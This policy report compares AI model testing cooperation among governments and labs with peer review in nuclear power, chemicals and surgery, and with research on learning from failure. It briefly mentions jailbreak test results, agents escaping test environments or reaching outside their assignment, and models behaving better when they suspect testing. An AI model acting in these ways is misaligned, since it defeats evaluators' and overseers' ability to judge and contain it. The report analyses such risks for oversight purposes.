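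The British institute's software has probably spread its methods further than any agreement has. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations. A test written in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver sets out how the model should attempt them, including its instructions, its tools and the number of tries. The scorer marks the result, either by applying a fixed rule or by using another model to grade it. Inspect also logs each run, so a tester can check whether a failure came from the model's lack of skill or from a broken tool.

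A system card may give a score but omit the number of attempts the model had. Someone who receives the Inspect code can look up that number, rerun the test and change one setting at a time. METR moved its main measurements to Inspect, and Anthropic built its testing tool Petri on it. Their engineers work with the software every day, so these are cases of actual adoption. But engineers can't learn from the code the judgement that elicitation takes, and a faulty default setting would affect everyone who keeps it.

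### Three institutes test one model

In November 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text.

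The institutes warned afterwards that seemingly small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques that hosting companies use to make a model cheaper to run. One such technique stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but can make the model slightly less accurate. Two institutes can therefore believe they are testing the same model while running different versions of it. They may also word the instructions differently, or one institute's marking program may accept "about 40" when the expected answer is "40" while the other's rejects it. Readers of a system card would rarely notice these differences.

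Singapore's institute led a second exercise that examined language in much more depth, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model graded the answers and people then reviewed them.

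The same model could be safer in one language than in another, and the size of the gap depended on the type of harm. Some of the variation came from the models' safeguards, but the automatic grader was also less reliable in some languages, so part of an apparent weakness could be a grading error. Human reviewers also had difficulty classifying some responses. If a model warned a user that fraud is illegal and then explained how to commit it, one reviewer might count the warning as a refusal, while another might count the explanation as harmful help.

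The institutes recommended translations that fit the local culture, tougher checks on the automatic grader and clearer instructions for reviewers. For example, a prompt about stealing from an American bank account may need to refer to a mobile payment service when testers use it in Kenya. The network offered local knowledge that a lab in San Francisco would have trouble working out alone and could not get from exchange with other American companies.

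In a third exercise, in 2025, the network tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on which models were dangerous. That makes sense for a young science, but it limits what the exercises can teach about release decisions. The teams mostly used models that were already available, and no launch depended on the results.

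### What Chinese developers borrowed

These forums have had little influence on the release procedure that Chinese developers follow. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. It needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions.

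Stelling and colleagues could not find measurable limits of this kind in any of the twelve companies' frameworks. But the Chinese tests mainly cover a model's outputs, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass them all and still be able to attack a hospital's computers.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework covers the dangers that Western frameworks emphasise and divides risk management into six stages, from identifying a danger to deciding who is responsible for it. It describes each danger in terms of where a developer deploys the model, who or what might cause harm, and which capability would make the harm possible. It then sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for an intolerable risk.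 Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model and monitor it as usual. Between the lines, the developer needs to strengthen safeguards and restrict access. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

The laboratory used the method to test recent frontier models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons, and it called for more detailed study. It had done more than many signatories of the Seoul commitments by publishing a threshold, applying it and acknowledging where the evidence was too weak to decide.

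Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, had already signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. The table compares these commitments with the Seoul commitments and the Shanghai framework.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is behind it** | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Seventeen companies | A laboratory and a consultancy |
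| **Tests for dangers** | Yes | Yes | Yes, with published results |
| **Thresholds for severe risk** | Each company sets its own | None | Yellow and red lines |
| **Deadline for publishing a framework** | February 2025 | None | None |

The Chinese companies adopted red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, set up dedicated safety teams, and promised more openness. They left out the thresholds and the duty to stop. The Shanghai framework includes both and uses the word "intolerable" much as the Seoul commitments do, though the word could have come from older international risk-management standards that the framework draws on. The framework is voluntary guidance for developers.

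Leading Chinese companies have published much less about tests for severe risks than about their models' abilities. DeepSeek is a partial exception. Its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, includes safety tests. The company rated the model's own safeguards as moderate, about level with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It said that an additional filter made the service safer, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that filter.

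CAISI published harsher results the same month. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8%. DeepSeek's engineers could learn from that figure even though CAISI hadn't offered it as help. But the American government presented the study as part of its competition with China, which gave DeepSeek a reason to distrust it. The company also could not correct any mistakes in the set-up before publication.

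### Meetings outside official channels

Scientists from both countries have been able to talk more freely when they do not represent their governments. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva for talks that the Financial Times revealed the following January. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua University, but Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu did not attend, so it lacked the people who would have had to change their tests.

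The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists, have been more public. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers about its behaviour. Sixteen months later, the Shanghai laboratory tested models for self-replication, deception, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The close overlap suggests influence, though Western labs had already been testing for several of these dangers.

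More than 100 researchers and officials from eleven countries, including China and the United States, met in Singapore in 2025 and agreed on a list of research priorities. They looked for problems on which rivals could cooperate without giving up an advantage, such as how to measure a risk or keep a system under control. Meetings like this help participants agree on a shared vocabulary, and scientists may take new questions back to their labs. But such meetings are a poor way to share the details of a failed test, because company employees need permission to discuss one and professors seldom know about it.

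### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led a first conversation about AI between the two governments during trade talks in New York, as Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council promised one "in November 2026". The announcements also used different names for the technology, because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence".

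On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the talks to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

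As of 3 December, there was no public confirmation that the promised dialogue had taken place or that the governments had postponed it. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the dialogue was meant to be a separate meeting. Two days later, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. They may have met quietly, but nobody outside the talks could yet use anything the two sides had said about testing.

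The incident channel has a clearer use, since an agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a computer in China within seconds. It also needs much more preparation than the announcements suggest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggests that one trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

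Chan's threshold would leave out most near misses, from which the two sides may learn more because they can discuss them before anyone is hurt. A low threshold would bring in more cases but also more false alarms, and with each report a country would reveal something to a rival about what its models can do. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

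Chinese commentators close to the talks have seen the channel as a way to learn. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wants the governments to agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which events each must report, how fast and with what information. It argues in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that nobody can build up a record of cases without notification, or see how the risks develop without those cases. That is a good argument for sharing explanations as well as warnings through the channel.

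### Secrecy, chips and changes of government

The two governments also have reasons to hold back the most useful details. A thorough test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain information that would help someone build one. An American official who explains elicitation techniques to Chinese testers could also help Chinese developers catch up. The governments could more safely share how they count attempts, check for contamination or keep an agent inside its test environment, because none of these would reveal much about a particular model.

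Export controls make even that harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. After the summit, Bessent said that American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials who hear that may well suspect that a question about their tests is an attempt to find out how far behind they are.

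Elections can also undo an arrangement. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The next month, Reuters reported that the American delegation to the Paris summit would not include staff from the US AI safety institute. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. In June the administration renamed its institute and gave it more work on competition with foreign models.

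The exchange between technical staff lasted better than the declarations. OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with the American institute that September. Britain also changed government, six weeks after the Seoul summit, and the new government kept the institute and its software. A testing team with employees, code and working relations with the labs is harder to abandon than a joint statement, although a government can still cut the team's budget.

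Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Seoul commitments at least had a text and a date, so a small watchdog group could check the companies against them, but only by reading what the companies published. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, by contrast, sends experts from other companies into a member's plant to watch the staff at work.

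## What peer exchange has achieved in nuclear power, chemicals and surgery

Companies and professionals in several older industries have inspected each other's work for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect their plants. About ten years later, American chemical manufacturers adopted a common code of conduct called Responsible Care. Heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont began pooling the results of their operations in 1987 and later visited each other's hospitals. The table compares the three programmes, describing Responsible Care as it was before outside certification became compulsory in 2005.

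| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Heart surgery (northern New England) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who inspects** | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Each company assesses itself, with a limited peer review from 1996 | Staff from other hospitals |
| **Who sees the result** | The operator, other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator's staff | The trade association | The hospitals, without surgeons' names |
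| **What happens to a poor performer** | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums and, rarely, a report to the regulator | Offers of help and pressure at meetings | Data and advice, but no penalty |
| **What changed** | Plants became much more reliable, but INPO's share is unknown | Pollution fell no faster than at other companies, though accidents may have fallen | Deaths fell by 24% against expectation, but also fell elsewhere |

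### Nuclear operators in each other's plants

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and part of the core melted. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had written a warning about the first event, but nobody passed it on to Three Mile Island.

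The utilities founded INPO that December, and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team of around twenty people, some of them on loan from other operators, spends two weeks on site. They watch crews deal with emergencies on a simulator, follow maintenance jobs and compare what staff do with what the procedures require. The team then reports its findings to the company's chief executive and to the plant's managers, who have to explain how they will correct each problem. The team members on loan also take ideas back to their own plants.

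INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but once a year it shows them, with plant names, to the chief executives of all the member companies. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face people who understand the rating and whose own companies would suffer from an accident at the plant. A poor rating also costs money, because the operators' jointly owned insurer considers it when setting premiums.

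The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down, backs up this system. Its staff can read INPO's reports, and INPO can turn to the NRC if an operator refuses to improve. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shared an assessment with the NRC. Each time the NRC carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

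INPO can also take its concerns to a company's board. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and the company's two most senior executives left within months.

The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the fullest account of INPO's early years, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He describes INPO's success as surprising and calls its method "communitarian regulation", in which an industry acts as a community that holds its members to shared standards. But he doesn't think INPO could have succeeded alone, and King and Lenox quote his description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

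American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, largely because they broke down less often and spent less time under repair. It's impossible to say how much INPO contributed to this. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better training and control rooms and stationed inspectors at every plant. In the 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running, and some of the weakest plants closed. There are also no non-members to compare INPO's members with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly all the companies in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify.

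INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant. Devanney, who criticises nuclear regulation on his blog, complains that the large utilities control INPO and that it has no competitors. He also says that a plant's dues are about as high as its liability insurance premium. The NRC evidently still values its relationship with INPO, since the two jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

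The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) took peer review to the rest of the world. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded it in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its teams work much as INPO's do, but WANO has less power over operators that ignore them, because its members answer to dozens of national regulators and don't all share an insurer.

The Fukushima accident showed that a review's scope matters as much as its quality. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose operator belonged to WANO. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid much less attention to whether its design could withstand such a flood. Afterwards, the members agreed to hold reviews every four years and to have them cover plant design and preparation for severe accidents.

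### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's own polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between companies. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care to improve the industry's performance and image, and required every member to adopt it.

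The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which specified what a company should do but not what it should achieve. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

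King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories have to file with the government, for 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these plants, and 130 of those companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. A plant counted as dirty for its type if it emitted more than this and clean if it emitted less.

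Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and to pollute more than others of their type. After the programme began, their emissions relative to comparable plants improved more slowly than those of non-members. Non-members' annual rate of reduction also rose more after 1990, by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than two for members.

King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse. When they compared each company with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than others at the start. But the study found no sign that membership helped. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have given companies a smokescreen,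 because outsiders could no longer tell a serious company from one that had only signed up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this study had not properly accounted for why companies joined. A company that struggles to reduce its pollution might join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. They therefore looked for things that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting the plant in question. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has less to lose by joining, but this shouldn't change the pollution from its plant in Louisiana. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimate that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members. At their sample's average rate of improvement, about 4% a year, that would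 undo roughly four years of progress.

The results for accidents are better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

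That figure is much less certain than it looks. The same two economists' slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 and 1.12 a year per 100 plants. The reduction appears only after a statistical correction for the kind of company that joined, and it is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

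Still, the programme could plausibly have reduced accidents but not pollution. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and those from leading companies put pressure on laggards at regional meetings. Their attention can prevent accidents at fairly low cost, and every accident avoided saves the company money. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and a company may gain little from cutting emissions that the law permits.

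The association made its checks stricter in stages. From 1996, people from other member companies reviewed each company's management systems, but they did not audit its compliance with regulations. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes an informal test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies the facilities had promised to make public. About one in ten answered all nine. When the group tried again in 1998, two years after the reviews began, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

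From 2005, members had to be certified by an independent auditor. Li and colleagues compared accidents at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change and found no significant effect. They also found no significant benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010. Perhaps most of the programme's benefit came in its early years, or other companies had caught up. Certification seems to have done more to reduce pollution than accidents. Li and colleagues cite an early version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) as evidence that, after certification became compulsory, members cut their emissions by more than they had raised them before.

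Toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry as a whole also fell by almost half between 1987 and 1996. Michael Lenox attributed the drop mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Surgeons compare their death rates

In 1987 the federal government published hospital death rates for older patients. Heart surgeons in northern New England doubted that the figures properly accounted for how ill their patients had been, so they collected their own data on coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery. Across about 3,000 operations, death rates adjusted for patients' health still ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% among hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% among surgeons (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020, *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement*).

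To improve, the surgeons then received regular reports on their results in 1990 and 1991, trained in quality improvement and visited other hospitals. Visits make sense because Huckman and Pisano's research suggests that a surgeon's results depend partly on the particular hospital, and a table of death rates can't show how its nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons work together.

Gerald O'Connor and colleagues reported the results in *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality associated with coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (1996). All 23 heart surgeons in the three states took part, and the study covered 15,095 patients between July 1987 and July 1993. In the 6,488 operations after the programme, there were 74 fewer deaths than expected from earlier results and the patients' condition. This was a reduction of 24%, which implies about 234 deaths instead of 308.

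The study had no control group, so anything else that made bypass surgery safer in those years could have contributed to the fall. In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) looked at neighbouring Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of results. Death rates there, adjusted for patients' health, were 35% lower in 1992 than in 1990, and 42% lower in 1994. Deaths among older patients followed similar trends in the United States as a whole.

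This seriously challenges the idea that the programme caused the whole improvement. It doesn't prove that the programme achieved nothing, because Massachusetts hospitals may have made similar changes on their own, and some may have learned from their neighbours. Nobody can now tell how many of the 74 patients would have survived without the programme. Ghali and colleagues called for direct evaluations of such programmes.

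The group has run for more than 30 years. Hospitals receive reports and hold meetings three times a year, and staff check the records against hospital bills so that no hospital can leave out its failures. Iribarne and colleagues found that the death rate fell from 3.4% in 1987–1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, even though patients had become sicker. The national rate in 2017 was also 1.8%, so the region was no longer ahead of the country as a whole on this measure. The study also can't separate the effects of the data, the training and the visits.

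### When exchange changes practice

The three cases suggest that four things help peers change each other's practice: measurable outcomes, on-site observation, consequences for poor performance and a shared stake in the industry's reputation. None of the studies tested all four together, and the strongest improvement, in nuclear power, is the hardest to attribute to peer exchange.

#### Outcomes that people can count

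Surgeons could see whether they were improving because they agreed on what to count and had enough cases. A single hospital that expects 20 deaths a year could easily have 15 or 25 by chance. Across the region, O'Connor and colleagues expected about 308 deaths. Chance would typically move that total by about 18 either way, so a fall of 74 was unlikely to be random variation. Responsible Care members mostly counted the practices they had introduced, so they learned little about whether those practices worked.

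AI labs have few serious incidents, and a lab can learn almost nothing from having two in one year and one in the next. Nuclear operators have the same problem with meltdowns, so they track workers' radiation doses and lesser events such as unplanned shutdowns. Airlines similarly collect pilots' confidential reports of mistakes that harmed nobody. Labs could, for example, count how often their agents try to reach systems outside their assignment and compare the rates.

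To make the comparison fair, labs would have to agree on what counts as an attempt and adjust for the difficulty of the work, as surgeons adjust for how ill their patients are. Otherwise a lab that gives its agents the riskiest tasks would look careless. A lab with good monitoring would also find more attempts than one that hardly looked, just as honest reporting may have made some chemical companies seem dirtier. Models that behave better when they suspect they are being tested would make the figures even harder to interpret.

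#### Someone who watches the work

INPO's teams and the New England surgeons watched other people work, while chemical companies mainly reported on themselves by filling in forms. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange findings but don't inspect each other. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, neither company's staff watched how the other ran its own tests or decided on a release.

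Competition makes such visits difficult. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by regulators, so one utility could use another's ideas without taking its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks with Anthropic's testing team might learn how to improve OpenAI's next product. Labs could limit peer visits to subjects with less commercial value, such as how they contain agents during a test or respond to an alarm.

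Evaluators can do some of the same work without being competitors, but the lab usually sets the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) said that developers could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used confidential information. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best practice at that time, and the second would require more access, less reliance on the company's own statements and a review of the organisation as well as its models. Anthropic has since taken a step towards the second level with the access it has given METR. OpenAI's narrower projects carry the risk that WANO discovered at Fukushima, which is that a reviewer can do excellent work on the agreed subjects while the worst danger lies outside them.

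#### Consequences for poor performance

King and Lenox concluded that an industry may need penalties from "informed outsiders" to stop members from taking credit for a programme without doing the work. The surgeons don't fit this view easily, because their results improved without any formal penalty. But they had strong reasons of their own to want fewer deaths, and saving a patient did not put them at a disadvantage against a rival. Outside pressure matters most when the safer course costs a company more than it saves, which also fits the contrast between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry.

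AI labs face both situations. Protecting against theft serves a lab's own interests, so advice on how to do it should spread without much pressure. But delaying a profitable model is expensive, and a lab has little reason to follow a rival's example unless someone can penalize it for refusing. The US has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI labs, and the fines in California's frontier AI law are very small for a company with billions in revenue.

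Insurers could add some pressure, as they do in nuclear power. If the labs jointly owned an insurer, each would help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to care about their tests. But an insurer would have little history from which to estimate how likely a disaster is. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

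#### A reputation the whole industry shares

According to Nash, who studied environmental codes in American industry, trade associations imposed them where the public and the government thought companies lacked self-control or were unsafe. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. It also has only a handful of leading labs, far fewer than the chemical companies that King and Lenox studied, so a lab that ignored its promises would be easier to spot.

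A shared reputation isn't enough by itself, though. The chemical companies had one, and it gave them a reason to look responsible whether or not they were. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that when one company's failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave the work to the others. An AI lab may even gain from a rival's accident, because a business that loses confidence in one AI model can often switch to another company's within days. Utilities in the 1980s could hardly win a neighbour's customers after a nuclear accident.

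## Whether organisations learn from failure: evidence from rockets, mines, airlines and hospitals

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led nuclear operators to set up their peer reviews, and most serious accidents lead at least to an inquiry. It is harder to tell whether organisations fail less often afterwards. Researchers have studied this using records of rocket launches, mining accidents, flights and surgical operations. Most early statistical studies concluded that organisations learn a good deal from failure, but in 2017 two business-school researchers showed that the usual method can appear to show such learning even in random numbers.

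### Early evidence that failure teaches

Rockets suit this kind of research because they fail fairly often and publicly. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches by companies and governments in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Using logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome varies with other factors, they found that organisations that had already had failures were less likely to fail later than those that had had none. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that they found little significant learning from success.

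Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly organisations lose what they have learned. An organisation kept 89% of the knowledge from a failure after a year, but only 34% of the knowledge from a success. At those rates, 56% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, and less than 1% from a success.

Lessons seem to fade faster in coal mines. Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) examined fatal accidents in American coal mining from 1983 to 2006. There were 938 in a sample of 20,864 mines, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*. A fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85% less likely over the next two years. The effect then weakened, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7% for only a year.

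The 85% figure may rest on very few accidents. Madsen says an average mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years. If every mine had that average risk, only seven or eight of the 938 sites would have a second fatal accident within two years by chance, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. The real numbers are probably higher because large mines have more accidents, but repeat accidents are still rare.

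Mines learned much less from one another. A fatal accident at one American mine reduced the chance of a fatal accident at any other by only 2.5% to 3%. This effect grew stronger after three or four years, which BYU News attributes to tighter regulation, and then tapered off.

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, looked for the same kind of learning among American commercial banks. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own local market improved its chances of survival more than those elsewhere. Local managers may hear more about why a nearby bank got into trouble, and they lend to similar customers. But a bank can also gain a failed competitor's customers, and researchers studying survival have to separate that benefit from learning.

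Variety in the causes of accidents may matter as well. In *Learning From Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents than airlines whose errors had similar causes. The researchers think that varied causes make a company search more deeply, whereas a company with similar errors can settle for a simple explanation such as blaming the pilot. An earlier version of the study, Haunschild and Ni's *Learning from Complexity* (2000), found this benefit only at specialist airlines. Airlines with a wider range of business learned from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

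### How random data can look like learning

Researchers who observed organisations at work had reached more pessimistic conclusions. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson studied nurses and found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. Edmondson also asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy, which gives staff good reason to keep quiet about failures.

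Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, wanted to know why these observers saw so little learning when the statistical studies found so much. They suspected the regression that many of the studies used, which in its simplest form is:

Failureₜ = α + β₁ × (successes before attempt t) + β₂ × (failures before attempt t) + eₜ

Failureₜ is 1 if attempt t fails and 0 if it succeeds, α is a starting level, and eₜ stands for chance. β₁ is the change in risk that goes with each additional earlier success, and β₂ is the change that goes with each additional earlier failure. Researchers read a negative β₂ as learning from failure, because a company with more past failures then looks safer. A positive β₁ suggests complacency, because a company looks more dangerous the more successes it has had.

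#### Why each run of successes forces a slope

Suppose a company launches ten rockets and its risk of failure never changes. By chance, the fourth and seventh launches fail. The table groups the launches by the number of earlier failures.

| Earlier failures | Launches | Outcomes | Earlier successes at each launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | Success, success, success, failure | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
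| 1 | 5 to 7 | Success, success, failure | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 8 to 10 | Success, success, success | 5, 6, 7 |

Launches in a group all have the same number of earlier failures, so a group can end only with a failure, and that failure is always the launch with the most earlier successes in its group. A straight line through the outcomes of launches 1 to 4 therefore has to slope upwards, as if each success had made the next launch riskier, and so does a line through launches 5 to 7. The last group has no failure yet, so its line is flat. The regression combines the groups and produces a positive β₁.

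The launches just after a failure succeeded, even though they had at least as many successes behind them as the launch that failed. The regression fits this pattern by making β₂ negative. For these ten launches, β₁ is 0.29 and β₂ is −0.76. Taken at face value, β₂ would mean that each failure cut the risk of another by 76 percentage points, even though the company is assumed to have learned nothing.

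Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect. The false effect is very large here because the sample is tiny, but a longer record has the same problem.

#### Why the usual significance test fails

Researchers normally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The usual calculation assumes that the effects of chance events die away, but in a running total they last. If a company loses a rocket through bad luck in its first year, that failure stays in its total permanently, and the effects of later chance events add to it. The total can therefore drift far from its expected path by chance alone.

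Statisticians call this the unit root problem, and it makes the usual significance threshold far too easy to pass. Bennett and Snyder compare it to measuring water's temperature in Fahrenheit and using a Celsius chart to check whether it is boiling.

#### A thousand attempts without any learning

To see how much the two faults matter, Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. In their example series, six attempts failed. A regression that included only the number of earlier successes correctly showed no effect.

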